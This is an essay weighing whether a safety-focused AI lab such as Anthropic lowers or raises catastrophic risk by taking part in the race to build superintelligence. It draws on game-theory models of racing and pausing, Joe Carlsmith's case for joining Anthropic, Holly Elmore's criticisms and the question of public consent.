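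In most of the newer models, more competitors still mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Anthropic's reasoning is less selfish, because it thinks it can lower the risk, but every firm in such a race can have a sensible reason to take part even when all of them would prefer a slower race. Competition doesn't always cause haste, however. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms sometimes wait too long because they hope to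 learn from a rival's experiments.

In one scenario in Gan's model, three labs race from automated coding to AI that outdoes the best human scientists in 18 months, and the risk is 75%. With two labs, the race takes almost 28 months and the risk is 53%. This comparison assumes the third lab is no safer than the others. But even if it posed no danger itself and raced just as fast, the risk would be about 60% by the model's formula, because the other two labs would speed up to compete with it.

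These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, assumed a value for winning, and then chose how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. If arriving early mattered half as much, the risk with three labs would be 49%. The model does show that *h* could be large enough to outweigh any plausible advantage in safety, so a lab that leaves it out hasn't made its case for racing.

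### Would it help if one lab stopped?

If adding a lab can do so much harm, removing one might do a lot of good. The usual reply is that rivals would carry on and hire its former staff. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes using up a lead from dropping out of the race. A lab that drops out can still publish safety research, but the remaining labs would keep creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

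Gan tests this by having one of the three labs cut its research almost to nothing. The other two reduce the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three labs to the same low level would cut the risk to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would, and Gan stresses how little that is.

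But 18 percentage points would be an extraordinary achievement for one company. By Gan's formula, about 14 of them come from removing the lab's own danger, and only about four from its rivals slowing down. So the case for stopping is much stronger if every frontier lab is a separate source of danger. If only the winner's system matters, a careful lab that stops gives its chance of winning to a less careful one.

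Stopping would also do more good if it persuaded others to stop. Carlsmith gives an example in which the best choice can depend on what the other side does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other side does and 10% if both go slowly. If the other side races, you have a reason to race too. If it goes slowly, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the others to. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

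*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates when a lab should pause rather than race. It assumes that winning has value *W*, catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and nothing changes if both sides pause. If the other side pauses, a lab should pause too when the chance of catastrophe is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). A lab that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore pause at any risk above 10%, provided the other side does the same.

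Some of the industry's leaders say they have these preferences. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with that exchange and ask what an agreement would require. In their model, if the danger is high enough and each firm can immediately see when the other stops, one firm's decision to stop leads the other to stop. If firms have little trust that their rivals are rational, they race until disaster. Seeing a rival's decisions sooner doesn't always help, because a firm may then prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

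Real competitors may also want different things. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that he rejects the idea that everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. Carlsmith makes the similar point that a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever the others do.

These models leave out the shock of a company worth more than a trillion dollars closing its main business because it feared a catastrophe. Governments and employees of other labs might take the danger far more seriously, or they might decide that the company had panicked. There is no close precedent to judge by. Anthropic would at least gain more by offering to stop if others do than by stopping silently, because rivals would then know that their restraint would not be wasted.

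### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) is an unusual defence of working there because it concedes so much to the company's critics. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that the company could play an important part in that outcome, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk, and the only justification he finds viable is that someone else might build it anyway.

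Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world. Frontier companies can do things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most advanced models and sharing credible evidence of danger, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. When he imagines the industry without the company, he writes, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case." He adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. This matters because many of them might have worked on safety in governments or non-profits, or made a rival more careful from the inside.

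Carlsmith also denies that his decision depends on the company's overall effect. He argues that a person can do good inside a harmful institution if their own work counteracts the harm. This is reasonable for someone who works on Claude's character, but harder to apply to a researcher whose job is to make the next model more capable. The blogger awestover, who regrets having been too critical of Anthropic, argues that such researchers, if they can't be persuaded to do anything else, should work at Anthropic because it has a better safety culture. That is good advice for someone who would otherwise go to a more careless company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should offer the job.

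One reader found it "incredible" that such an essay by Carlsmith ended with him taking the job, and thought he should work towards an international treaty instead. That is a fair challenge to his choice of career, but a person can consistently think that a race should not exist and that one of the racers improves it.

Carlsmith's case is weaker on leaving the race. He doesn't want Anthropic to shut down on its own now, but thinks a time may come when it should drop out and turn to advocacy or public safety research. He wishes he were more confident that it would. Another reader asked what conditions would make dropping out right, and whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. Carlsmith's essay doesn't name the conditions. Without them, neither he nor the company can easily tell when the argument for staying no longer holds.

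### Does a careful racer make the race respectable?

Carlsmith compares a race that includes Anthropic with one that doesn't. Holly Elmore of PauseAI thinks this leaves out the possibility of no race. In her view, Anthropic relies on "selective counterfactuals" when it claims to crowd out worse developers but ignores what it could do to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Nate Soares similarly says the company must try to change its circumstances.

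Elmore also argues that a "self-proclaimed 'good guy'" protects the rest of the industry, because many people won't oppose AI developers as a group if one of them seems responsible, and this makes them all harder to regulate. She thinks Anthropic's story also let idealistic young people who wanted to work on safety feel justified in making AI more capable instead.

Her argument can change the result of the comparison. Suppose that if the careful lab stays out, there is a 20% chance that governments impose a joint slowdown, which cuts the risk to 10%. If they don't, the risk is 30%, so the total risk is 26%. If the lab joins, the risk in a continuing race falls to 29%, but suppose its reassuring presence halves the chance of a slowdown. The total risk is then about 27%, so joining raises it even though the race itself is safer. If the lab's warnings instead raise the chance of a slowdown to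 25%, the total risk falls to about 24%.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic has raised or lowered that chance. In January Amodei was still telling people that a halt was untenable, which supports Elmore's view. But Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that after his September essay, Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back work on the tools for an international slowdown. A small research group could hardly have got that response from its competitors. And if Anthropic had never existed, other companies would still have claimed to be the responsible one, as OpenAI did before Anthropic was founded. Elmore has found a real drawback, but she hasn't shown that it outweighs the benefit of Anthropic's influence.

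### Risk without consent

Another objection is that almost nobody who would bear the risk has agreed to it. This objection applies whether the total risk goes up or down. Elmore thinks it is evil to try to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus that it is safe and "the consent and representation of the public". Carlsmith chose to work at Anthropic, but he also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

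A careful lab can reply that it isn't imposing a new risk, because people already face a 30% risk of catastrophe and its joining the race would lower that to 27%. But the three-point reduction is a net figure. If the lab's failures are independent of its rivals', then in 7.2% of cases the lab avoids a catastrophe that a rival would have caused, and in 4.2% it causes one that a rival would have avoided. Most people think it is wrong to kill one person to save two, even though fewer people die.

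The comparison with killing is imperfect, because here the same people stand to gain and to lose. Each person's own chance of survival improves, so someone who believed the race was unstoppable might well agree to let the lab join. But a surgeon who expects an operation to help still has to ask a patient who is awake. The public can be asked too, and the available evidence suggests it would choose something else. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

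No company can ask eight billion people for their consent one by one. Societies usually permit risky activities through laws, which is how people come to accept the danger from strangers' cars and nuclear power stations. Carlsmith wants similar laws for AI, which would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that a system met clear safety standards. National laws of that kind would take the decision away from people who profit from it, though they would not amount to consent from the rest of the world.

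Without such laws, the objection probably shouldn't be absolute. If a lab had excellent evidence that joining would cut the risk from 30% to 5%, it would be strange to insist that the lab stay out because nobody had voted. The smaller and less certain the gain, the harder it is to justify acting without permission. A lab that expects, by its own estimates, to cut the risk from 30% to 29% has a very weak claim to decide for everyone else.
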